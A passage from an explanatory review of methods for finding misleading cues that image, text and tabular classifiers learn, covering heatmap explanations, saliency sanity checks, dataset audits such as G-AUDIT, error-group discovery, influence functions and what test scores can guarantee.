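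Their explanations came from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts with the model's output and distributes it backwards until every pixel has a share. If c_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer, and R_j is the share that unit j has received, then unit i receives

R_i = Σ_j (c_ij / Σ_k c_kj) · R_j

where k runs over all the units that feed into j. The pixels' shares add up to the original output, and one can display them as a heatmap.

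For some horse pictures, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's watermark. Cutting out the watermark made the older classifier much less confident but hardly affected the network. Pasting the watermark onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Training on the same horse photographs had therefore produced one classifier that relied on the watermark and one that did not, although the network had also been trained on other images beforehand.

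Comparing heatmaps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *spectral relevance analysis* to sort them automatically. It shrinks all the heatmaps for a class to the same small size and groups similar ones together. It estimates the number of groups using eigenvalues, a series of numbers calculated from the similarities between heatmaps. A large jump between consecutive eigenvalues indicates clearly separate groups. A person then checks whether each group represents a sensible way to recognise the object.

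The analysis found four groups among the older classifier's heatmaps for horses. One group highlighted horses and riders, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the watermark, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures. The researchers already knew about the watermark, so this result only confirmed that the method could find it.

A cue that the method found in the neural network is better evidence that it can find something unexpected. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had filled in the borders of images that weren't square. In aeroplane pictures, this usually produced a uniform strip of blue, which the network had learned to use to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. When they changed how they filled the borders, the network's output changed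 considerably.

Each cue was always in about the same part of the frame, which probably helped the analysis. It compares small heatmaps by where they are bright, so it may fail to group the heatmaps for a cue that moves around.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

A *saliency map* is a heatmap that colours the parts of an input that seem to matter for a model's prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which measures how much a small change in each pixel of x would change the score S for a class. A saliency map can't help identify the cue a model uses if it would look the same for a different model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for this problem.

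One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so the map should change. The other test shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network has learned no real relationship between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

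Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient backwards, failed, and so did a method that combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. Two other methods gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after the researchers randomised several groups of layers, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the class had changed.

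Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that does not depend on the model, and found them very similar. Such a map is easy to trust because it outlines the animal, which a good classifier should use, so it could make a model that relies on snow appear to recognize wolves.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the parameter test depend on the images used. In its tests on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. So failing the original test does not prove that a method always ignores the model. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), where the maps of a new image network changed substantially after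 randomisation. Passing shows that a map depends on the model, but not that a person can use the map to find an unexpected cue.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this more demanding use in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They worked with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a cue to one class in each set, either a small text tag like those hospitals put on X-rays, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

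To confirm that a network relied on the cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had not assigned to that class. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images then switched to the class, and as sound if, for every cue and class, fewer than 10% switched. They then scored how visually similar the heatmaps from the two kinds of network were. A score of 0.2–0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the range of scores across four heatmap methods for the hand X-rays.

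| Comparison | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's heatmap and the cue's true location, cue present | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and sound networks' heatmaps, cue absent | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty and sound networks' heatmaps, cue present | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

When the image contained the tag, the heatmaps located it fairly well, but they mostly missed the blur. They also partly highlighted the tag for networks that didn't use it, and these heatmaps had a similarity of 0.46–0.61 to the tag's location. A user could therefore reject a sound network because it seems to rely on the tag.

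The second row represents a viewer who does not know about the cue and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this viewer to the tag. The figures only partly support this, because three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the two networks' heatmaps looked rather different. But a difference is useful only if the viewer can recognise it as a sign of a problem, and the heatmaps of two sound networks might differ just as much.

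The result for blur is also less certain, because an appendix table that seems to use the same comparison under another name gives similarities of 0.49–0.92 between the heatmaps and the blur's location.

The researchers also tested two methods that don't use heatmaps. One, TCAV, measures how strongly a network's score for a class depends on a concept chosen by the user. The user collects images that show the concept, trains a linear classifier to recognise it from the network's internal activity, and then calculates how shifting that activity towards the concept would change the score. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but was less reliable at detecting the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, TCAV gave similar results for the faulty and sound networks.

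The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It could reveal the tag, but only if the user chose to examine an image with a tag and noticed that the most influential training images had tags too.

Finally, they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants received a warning about possible misleading cues. The table shows the median answer, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

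| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and the TCAV results rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the median score for the faulty model from 4 to 3, a difference the researchers mark as statistically significant. The explanations therefore created some doubt, but a middling score does not show that people had found the cue, and the influential training images made people equally doubtful about the sound model.

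Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In one test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure that is supposed to reward highlighting the cue. They proposed instead to measure how much information an explanation contains about whether the model is faulty. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell faulty networks from sound ones using explanations from 70 of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks.

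With heatmaps, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time on one set of shapes and at least 98% of the time on the other. On the second set, it did almost as well with images that didn't contain the cue and came from unaffected classes. People could see no sign of a fault in those heatmaps. The heatmaps therefore contained the information, but the classifier could use it only because it had learned from many networks known to have that particular fault. Someone with a single network and no suspicion has no such examples. Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often cannot see the information, and call for new methods to extract it.

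### Why snow was an easy cue

Snow is visible, occupies part of the picture and has a name, so a person who sees it highlighted can immediately say what is wrong. The students were also looking at photographs that contained snow, and Adebayo and colleagues found that people can find a cue with heatmaps only if the images they examine contain it. The students' training in machine learning probably made them more like the participants who received a warning.

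The traces of JPEG compression that affected networks in earlier experiments have none of these advantages. People can hardly see them, they cover the whole image, and few people would think to name them. Hiding patches works badly for such a cue because every remaining patch still contains it. Suppose a photograph has ten patches, and any one of them is enough for the classifier to give a probability of 0.9. If every combination of hidden patches counts equally, the weight of each patch is

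w = 0.9 · (1/2)^9 ≈ 0.002

LIME would highlight almost nothing, even though the classifier relies entirely on the trace. Something similar can happen with real images. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, almost any region of an X-ray was enough on its own to identify its source.

Ribeiro and colleagues recognised this limit in 2016. If a model calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, they noted, no selection of patches can explain the decision. In principle, a user could test for compression with TCAV by collecting heavily compressed images and treating compression as a concept. But the user would have to think of compression first, and the results for blur suggest that TCAV might still miss it.

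One way around this is to use explanations to change the training, so that no person has to interpret them. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) search for the regions whose removal pushes a network towards a wrong class. They fill in those regions and train the network on the altered image with its original label, so that it learns to use the remaining evidence. For one version of CLIP, this improved accuracy by 5.70% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and by 18.04% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other depictions of the same objects. These tests measure general robustness, not whether the network stopped using a particular cue. The method works region by region, so it may do little about a trace that covers the whole image.

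### Features inside the network

Another approach is to examine the features a network has learned instead of testing a list of suspected cues. Adebayo and colleagues tried an automated form of TCAV that cuts images into segments and tests each kind of segment as a concept, so it cannot test a cue that does not form a separate segment. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

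Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, start from the network's own features. An ordinary ResNet-50 describes an image with 2,048 numbers, and its final layer uses all of them for every class, which is too many for a person to check. They kept the network's representation but fitted a new final layer with a penalty on its weights β_i:

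λ · Σ_i (α·|β_i| + (1 − α)·β_i²/2)

The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty, and α controls the balance between its two parts. The first part sets many weights to exactly zero, so each ImageNet class keeps only about 20 to 30 features. Accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

Reading only the largest weights of the original layer would have been misleading. With only the ten most heavily weighted features for each class, the original layer was 58.5% accurate and the new one 69.8%. People also understood the new layer better. They saw pictures representing five features of an unnamed class and had to predict which of three photographs the network would match most strongly to that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the new layer and 35.6% with the original. Random guessing would give 33.3%.

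Wong and colleagues then used the method on two versions of BERT, a language model, trained to recognise toxic comments. The first was known to treat mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and other researchers had trained the second to correct this. Wong and colleagues used LIME to find the words that activated each feature most. In the corrected model, words for such groups no longer counted towards toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words shown for features that counted against it. Adding "christianity" to three toxic comments lowered their toxicity scores from 0.52, 0.52 and 0.51 to 0.49, 0.48 and 0.45, so the model no longer classified them as toxic.

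This is a real discovery, because the people who corrected the model had not intended to reverse the bias. But the effect on the three comments was small, and they were already close to the threshold of 0.5. Researchers also had some reason to suspect the cue, since they already knew that mentions of these groups were a problem. Finally, the result applies only to the model with the new final layer, which may weight features differently from the original.

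Even with so few features, someone must work out what each one means. This is fairly easy with words. For images, Wong and colleagues used highlighted patches and computer-generated pictures that strongly activate a feature, but they note that pictures generated from ordinary networks are often hard to interpret. One of the 20 or 30 features for a class could respond to compression without anyone recognising it.

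## Which tests and audits find a misleading cue?

A model that relies on a misleading cue fails where the cue and the label disagree. Its errors can therefore reveal the cue without anyone having to interpret a heatmap, but an average can hide them. In the 2,000 selected photographs of wolves and huskies, the snow rule and the body rule have these accuracies:

| Group | Photographs | Snow rule | Body rule |
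|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 950 | 100% | 90% |
| Wolf off snow | 50 | 0% | 90% |
| Husky on snow | 50 | 0% | 90% |
| Husky off snow | 950 | 100% | 90% |
| Average over all photographs | 2,000 | 95% | 90% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 90% |

The snow rule averages 95% accuracy because the two groups it always fails on make up only 5% of the photographs. *Stratified evaluation* scores each group separately. The snow rule's average accuracy is five points higher than the body rule's, but its worst-group accuracy is 90 points lower.

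This test requires someone to label the background of every test photograph, so they must already suspect that the model relies on the background. The Warwick researchers could split their results by tumour grade because pathologists had recorded the grades.

The rare groups may also be too small to score reliably. A random test set of 400 of these photographs contains about ten huskies on snow. If a classifier gets all ten wrong, the 95% Wilson interval for its true accuracy on such photographs runs from 0% to 28%, which is low enough to reveal the snow rule. If it gets nine right, the interval runs from 60% to 98%, so a classifier that relies partly on snow could pass.

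ICT&health's *Bias bij medische AI blijft vaak buiten beeld* describes a review from Osaka Metropolitan University that applied this interval to studies of AI for detecting tuberculosis. It found that 67% of the reported datasets might have too few patients to assess accuracy for men and women separately. Of the 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products in the review, only 83 gave results by sex, age, or race or ethnicity.

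A performance gap between groups does not prove that a model relies on a misleading cue, because one group may have harder cases or fewer training examples. SciTechDaily's *What AI Learned From Cancer Slides Shocked Researchers* reports on a study led from Harvard Medical School that found gaps between patients of different race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks it tested. Its senior author, Kun-Hsing Yu, says the models infer these characteristics from the slides and rely on patterns linked to them, which the gaps alone could not prove.

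### Changing the background and keeping the animal

To find out whether snow causes the errors, a tester can change the snow and leave the animal alone. She cuts a husky out of a snowy photograph, pastes it onto grass and runs the classifier on both versions. The animal is equally hard to recognise in both, so that cannot explain a different answer. If x_i′ is photograph x_i with the other background, the share of answers that change is

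F = (1/n) · Σ_i 1[f(x_i′) ≠ f(x_i)]

where n is the number of photographs and the bracket counts 1 if the answers differ and 0 otherwise. F is 100% for the snow rule and 0% for the body rule.

Recording the classifier's probabilities as well can reveal a weaker reliance on the cue. Suppose body shape is right 96% of the time, and a classifier combines it optimally with snow. For a wolf-like animal, the odds in favour of a wolf are 456 to 1 (24 × 19) on snow and 24 to 19 off snow. The classifier answers "wolf" both times, so F is zero, but the probability it assigns to "wolf" falls from 99.8% to 56%.

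The same idea works for a whole test set. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) heavily compressed 1,000 photographs of skin lesions, choosing malignant lesions more often than benign ones, and trained networks to recognise malignancy. They then made a test set in which every benign lesion had the compression and no malignant one did. As the link between compression and malignancy in the training data grew stronger, the networks' AUROC on this test set quickly fell below 0.5, meaning that they tended to rate benign lesions as more likely to be malignant than the malignant ones.

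Editing an image tests only the cue that someone thought to change, and it can introduce new cues. A husky pasted onto grass has cut edges and the wrong lighting, and the classifier may respond to those. Pasting the husky onto a different snowy background is a useful control because it adds the same kind of edges but keeps the snow.

### Showing only part of the input

A partial-input test removes the core feature. For example, the tester erases the animal from a photo and keeps the background, or gives the model a question about a picture without the picture. If the model's accuracy stays above chance, the remaining input must contain a cue.

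Training a new model on partial inputs tests something different from giving those inputs to a finished model. A classifier trained only on the backgrounds of the 2,000 selected photographs could reach 95%, which would reveal a cue in the dataset, but a classifier trained on the whole photographs might not use that cue. Giving only backgrounds to a finished classifier tests that classifier, but a poor score doesn't rule out reliance on the background, because the pictures are so unlike its training photographs. The mirage study did both, withholding images from finished models and training a text-only model on the questions.

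These tests can also miss cues that work only in combination. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when a long question comes with a wide picture or a short question comes with a tall one, and "no" otherwise, with all four combinations equally common. Neither the question's length nor the picture's shape would help predict the answer by itself, but a model given both the question and the picture could get every answer right from length and shape alone.

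### Ranking attributes before training

Many datasets come with metadata, such as the hospital, date and size of each image. Testing a model for reliance on each of these attributes would take a lot of work. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed two audits that rank the attributes before anyone trains a model for the task. The first, Data AUDIT, works on images. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extended it to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing). A journal version appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026.

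Both audits give each attribute two scores. *Utility* is how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y, measured by their mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the attribute. With equal numbers of wolves and huskies, H(Y) is 1 bit. In the 2,000 selected photographs, knowing whether there is snow leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so snow has a utility of 0.71. In the original 4,000 photographs, its utility is zero.

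*Detectability* is how well a network can predict the attribute from the input. The researchers split the dataset into several parts, train a network on all but one, and use it to predict the attribute in the part they left out. They repeat this until every example has a prediction, then calculate the mutual information between the predictions and the true values. They adjust both scores for the number of categories and for agreement by chance.

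An attribute is a risk only if both scores are high. A photographer's name may correlate with the label, but a model can't use it if the image contains no sign of who took it. An attribute that is easy to see but unrelated to the label doesn't help a model predict the label.

An association with the label can make an attribute seem detectable when it isn't. If most wolves stand on snow, a network can predict snow by recognising wolves. Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this with an artefact that did not exist. They left the images unchanged and recorded the artefact at random, with varying degrees of association with malignancy. When the association was reasonably strong, networks trained to predict it did well above chance. The researchers therefore measure detectability among images with the same label:

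CMI(Â; A | Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A, Y)

Here Â is the network's prediction of the attribute. For the non-existent artefact, every confidence interval for this measure included zero.

This correction is appropriate when the label influences the input, as a disease influences a photograph of skin, but it can mislead when the input influences the label. In intensive care, for example, a disease and an injury can each contribute to a patient's death. Death is then a collider, and looking only at patients who died would make the disease and injury seem related even if they aren't. G-AUDIT omits the correction in such cases, so its users need to know which way the influence runs in their data.

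In tests with planted artefacts, Data AUDIT detected 32 of 36 combinations of artefact and strength of association. The four it missed all involved light JPEG compression, which barely affected the networks trained with it. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger losses when the researchers reversed the association.

### Rulers, cameras and missing temperatures

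Pavlak and colleagues then audited HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs from two sites. Earlier studies had found that networks could use rulers in such photographs as a sign of melanoma. In this audit, the source of the image ranked first, with higher utility and detectability than the others, followed by skin colour, rulers and ink markings. The researchers left age, sex and the lesion's place on the body out of the ranking because these are medically relevant.

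G-AUDIT's largest image test used ISIC 2019, with 25,331 skin-lesion images.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Drenkow and colleagues suggest that image size can be a proxy for the type of camera or the clinic. They resized and cropped all the images to the same dimensions, but a network could still recover the original size. The audit did not cover rulers or measure camera quality directly.

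Skin colour ranked second in HAM10000 but had no utility in ISIC 2019, which includes images from HAM10000. A ranking for one dataset may therefore not hold for another, even when the two overlap.

A utility of 0.05 is larger than it looks, because a yes-or-no cue with about 0.05 bits of mutual information agrees with a balanced label 63% of the time. To estimate the possible harm, Drenkow and colleagues planted an easily visible artefact with a chosen utility, trained a network on the altered data and tested it with the association reversed. When the artefact's utility matched that of year or image size, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the artefact is perfectly detectable and its association with the label reverses completely.

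A text audit covered 5,201 short passages from medical records that might contain stigmatising language. Each passage came with the patient's race and sex and the clinical specialty. In two of the three tasks, specialty had a higher utility than race or sex. A model that recognises the specialty could still perform differently by race or sex, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

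The tables contained 34,386 records of intensive-care patients, and the task was to predict who would die. Many of the most detectable attributes recorded that a measurement was missing. A missing temperature, for instance, appeared in the table as a negative number. The use of a ventilator and of several drugs was also highly detectable. The more detectable an attribute was, the easier it usually was to recover from the representation of a network trained to predict death. The rank correlation between detectability and ease of recovery was 0.75 to 0.92, depending on the kind of model that measured detectability.

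Someone with medical knowledge still has to decide which of these attributes are misleading. Ventilator use may be a good sign of how ill a patient is, whereas a missing temperature may reflect a hospital's habits. Drenkow and colleagues write that their audit would automatically detect cues such as chest drains, but it can do so only if someone has recorded which images show a drain. The audit also scores attributes one at a time, so it can miss combinations, and it cannot show that a particular model uses any of them.

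Metadata don't guarantee a trustworthy audit either. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in the representations of medical images, includes several detectors that need labelled attributes. On data without shortcuts, three of these detectors raised a false alarm every time, at every representation size tested. The toolkit relies on agreement between detectors, but agreement adds little if it comes from detectors that always raise an alarm.

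### Testing on data from somewhere else

*External validation* tests a finished model on examples that other people collected in other places. It requires a second labelled dataset, but testers don't need to suspect a particular cue. HealthDay's *Mobile Apps Rarely Meet Thresholds for Identifying Skin Lesions* (2026) reports such a test of ten apps on 193 patients, each with a lesion that a laboratory had diagnosed. Two apps flagged at least 90% of the malignant or premalignant lesions, and another correctly cleared at least 80% of the other lesions, but none did both. These results are a good reason not to rely on the apps, but they don't show why the apps did poorly. The cause could be a misleading cue, poor photographs or unusually difficult lesions.

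*Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* proposes a procedure for auditing models that predict whether two proteins interact. Researchers first compare a model's score on the original test set with its score on an independent dataset. If the scores suggest a bias, they change the training data or the model to test each possible cause.

A good score on an external dataset can mislead because that dataset may share the cue. The snow rule's accuracy on any collection is the share of photographs that show a wolf on snow or a husky off it. If another archive's wolf photographs were also taken in winter and that share is 93%, the rule's accuracy drops by only two points, so it seems to work well there too. Datasets can share a cue because they have a common source, as LAION and DataComp do, or because their annotators followed the same instructions. Sometimes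 the cue is common everywhere, like chest drains in patients with collapsed lungs.

A second dataset isn't a strong test just because it was collected far away. A collection from the next town in which half the huskies stand on snow would reveal a model's reliance on snow better than one from another continent with the usual backgrounds. A tester who suspects certain cues should check how they correlate with the label in the new data before interpreting the score.

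### Looking for groups of errors

*Error-group discovery* methods look for what a model's mistakes have in common. They need labelled examples, but no one has to mark the cue. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two main approaches. Earlier methods group the mistakes by the similarity of their representations, then use people or captioning software to describe each group. Newer ones use a model trained on images and text to tag the pictures with visual attributes, then group them by tag.

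On the selected photographs, the snow rule misclassifies only huskies on snow and wolves off it. Anyone who saw the mistakes sorted into those two groups would probably notice the backgrounds. On photographs chosen like the 20 in the 2016 experiment, the rule would make no mistakes, so there would be none to group.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) designed a method for networks that first predict named concepts, such as features of a bird, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. The method finds the concepts that most affect the network's answers on the examples it got wrong, then groups these examples by their concept predictions. The researchers compared it with five other methods on datasets with known error groups. For each known group, they took the best-matching discovered group and counted how many of its ten most typical members belonged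 to the known group. The table shows the average share for one version of the network.

| Method | Waterbirds | Celebrity portraits | Cats and dogs | Sums of two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konforti and colleagues | 78% | 92% | 82% | 95% |
| Domino | 72% | 63% | 70% | 44% |
| GEORGE | 22% | 49% | 83% | 17% |
| *HiBug2* | 20% | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| K-means | 11% | 17% | 21% | 5% |
| Spotlight | 5% | 0% | 20% | 5% |

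These scores probably overstate how well the methods would work in practice. The researchers used the known answers to choose the best-matching group, but a practitioner would have to look through all the groups without knowing which one matters. On Waterbirds, the concepts available to the network included the background, so someone had already named the misleading cue. New methods also often do best in the papers that introduce them. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports that its method usually ranked first on a benchmark of 886 settings, ahead of Domino and Spotlight, but Konforti and colleagues did not include that method in their comparison.

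Sorting a network's errors into groups can still correct a mistaken diagnosis. In one group of errors on the Waterbirds dataset, the network mistook land birds on water for water birds. Konforti and colleagues conclude that size and background together led to these errors. The background alone doesn't explain them, because the network classified about 80% of all land birds on water correctly. In this group, it had also wrongly predicted that the birds were medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds.

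But the descriptions of groups can be wrong. For one group of women whom the network had misclassified as men, a captioning-based method gave the explanation "native" and Domino gave "man". Collecting new photographs based on these words would probably not fix the problem.

Another kind of method looks for signs of a cue in the trained network's gradients, so it needs only the network and its training data. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, studied series of measurements, such as a robot's acceleration over time. For each class c and time t, they average the gradient of the loss L over the n_c training examples in the class, then divide the largest result by the sum:

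δ_t,c = |(1/n_c) · Σ_i ∂L/∂x_it|, SAG(c) = max_t δ_t,c / Σ_t δ_t,c

A high score means the gradient is concentrated at one moment. The researchers added a spike at the start of every training example in one class, which reduced test accuracy from 90% to 49% in one dataset. They chose 24 datasets on which the spike clearly did harm, and the score exceeded their threshold of 0.15 for the affected class in 19 of them. It also exceeded the threshold for the unaffected class in four.

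The method raised no false alarms on the original data, but one class scored 0.146, so a slightly lower threshold would have caused a false alarm. The researchers report no test of the threshold on other datasets. A cue spread over many moments might not produce a peak, so the method gives little evidence about cues like snow or JPEG compression.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Sometimes the cue is absent from the image that a model gets wrong. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to tell sheep from cows from photographs in which a red patch was a cue for sheep. The network often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A heatmap of such a photograph cannot highlight the missing patch. The researchers instead found the training image that most influenced the wrong answer and mapped which of its pixels mattered. The image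 showed a sheep, and the map highlighted the patch.

This is more encouraging than what Adebayo and colleagues found with influential training images, but a red patch is unusually easy to notice.

Most work of this kind uses *influence functions*, which estimate how a model's loss on one example would change if developers removed another from the training set and trained again. Retraining once for every example would take far too long, so the method uses the formula

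I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

where z is the training example and z′ is the prediction to explain. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest. H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. A large positive value means that removing z would probably make the model worse at z′. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which neural networks rarely do, and for large models even H has to be approximated.

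Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence methods find the training sentences responsible for what a model learned. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained others without the sentences that their filters identified as containing a particular grammatical pattern. If only the model trained with those sentences learned the pattern, the sentences were probably responsible, and an influence method should find them. For each training sentence, they subtracted its influence on an incorrect test sentence from its influence on a nearly identical correct one, then examined the ten highest-ranked sentences.

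Up to 86% of the sentences that influence methods ranked highest contained the right pattern for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". Ordinary word-matching software found the reflexive pronouns perfectly, though it did worse than the best influence method on two of the other three patterns. For facts linking two things, such as a country and its capital, at most 35% of the top sentences mentioned both.

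Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to complete "the boy hurt himself". But 22% of the top sentences for facts in the Wikipedia model had no verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."). The researchers attribute this to an adjustment in their calculations that favours very short texts. They trained each model only once, and all the models were far smaller than current commercial ones. For someone looking for a misleading cue, the top-ranked examples are therefore leads to test, not proof of what the model learned.

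### A workable order of checks

1. Record how the examples were collected, including the source, date, equipment and file size for each class. This is cheapest during collection, and later checks depend on it.
2. Measure the utility and detectability of every recorded attribute, and train a simple model on backgrounds or questions alone. These checks can reveal a problem before anyone pays for a full training run. Ask someone who knows the field which of the high-ranking attributes are legitimate.
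3. Count the test examples in every combination of label and suspected cue, and collect more where there are few or none. A model's accuracy on huskies on snow is impossible to measure without photographs of them.
4. Train the model and score each combination separately, with an interval around each score. The intervals help to distinguish a group on which the model really fails from one that is too small to judge.
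5. For each group with a low score, change the suspected cue and keep everything else the same. This separates reliance on the cue from other reasons for the errors, such as a shortage of training examples.
6. Look for groups among the remaining errors and trace some of the confident ones to training examples. These methods can suggest cues that nobody recorded, but they make enough mistakes that each suggestion should go back to step 5.
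7. Test the final model on data collected elsewhere, after checking how the suspected cues go with the label there. *Systematic auditing* puts this comparison near the beginning, which makes sense if there is enough outside data to divide in two. One part can then guide the search for cues, but the other should stay unused until the end, because choosing between models by their score on a dataset makes that score too optimistic.

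## What can be claimed to be known from a model's results?

Suppose a classifier scores 95% on held-out photographs of wolves and huskies. People might take the score as support for any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The classifier predicts the labels in this collection | A random sample of the collection that played no part in building the classifier |
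| It will predict them in a stated population, such as the animals in one park next winter | A labelled sample from that population, or good reason to think it has the same mix of groups |
| The animal itself carries information about the label | Accuracy above chance when nothing except the animal can help |
| The classifier has found what makes an animal a wolf | Research on wolves and dogs that does not depend on the classifier |

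The snow rule predicts the labels of the 2,000 selected photographs 95% of the time. Its accuracy in a given population depends on where the animals there stand, so training risk and deployment risk can differ. The 95% score is no evidence about the animals' bodies, because the rule ignores them.

To find out whether the animal itself helps a classifier tell wolves from huskies, a researcher could replace every background with plain grey and train a new classifier. If it beats chance, something inside the outline of the animal must help. That could still be a collar, if most of the huskies are pets. If she removes the collars and the classifier uses the width of the skull, she has found a difference between wolves and huskies, but she would need to study their ancestry and breeding to learn its cause.

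### What a test score guarantees

The claim about the collection has mathematics behind it. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain what the theory promises and when the promise lapses. If someone fixes a classifier first and then draws N test examples at random, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the score can be:

P(|score − true accuracy| ≥ t) ≤ 2·e^(−2Nt²)

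With 400 test photographs, the chance that a classifier's score differs from its true accuracy by ten percentage points or more is below 0.1%. This holds for any classifier, including one that only detects snow, but true accuracy here means accuracy on the distribution that supplied the test photographs.

The guarantee no longer holds if the researcher also uses the test set to choose the classifier. Choosing among M candidates makes the limit M times as large, so for 1,000 candidates it rises from less than 0.1% to about 67%, which is too high to be useful. If 100 classifiers all guess at random, the best of them will typically score about 56% on 400 photographs. Grote and colleagues conclude that a test set can be used only once. Versions of the theory exist for much larger families of models, but deep neural networks usually belong to families too flexible for it to give a useful limit,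 so their accuracy has to be estimated from test data that the developers have never looked at.

Choosing a model by its test score can cause *data leakage*, in which a model benefits from information that it would not have in real use. A random split can also cause leakage, even if nobody looks at the test set. A camera trap may take five pictures of the same wolf within seconds, and the split will put some of them in the training set and some in the test set. A classifier can then score well by recognising the scene. Relying on snow is a different fault. On new photographs collected in the same way, a classifier that relies on snow is as accurate as its test score suggests, but one that benefits from leakage is less accurate than its score suggests. Keeping all the pictures of one encounter on the same side of the split removes this kind of leakage, but does not stop a classifier from relying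 on snow.

There is no comparable guarantee for a new population. Grote and colleagues describe robustness as relative to a range of changes and a tolerable loss of accuracy, and someone has to specify both. The snow rule may be robust to a change of camera but not to a change of season. Using a model can also change the population, as when an epidemic forecast leads a government to impose a lockdown.

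### Link uncertainty

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that understanding a phenomenon through a model is usually limited more by *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, than by difficulty in following how the model works.

She starts with a model that anyone can follow. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved a coin whenever fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. This shows how segregation could arise from mild individual preferences, but it doesn't explain any actual city without evidence that people there move for such reasons. Researchers found some limited evidence of this only years later. One can learn from the model without knowing which coin moved when or what programming language ran the simulation. Complete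 transparency is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to explain a phenomenon.

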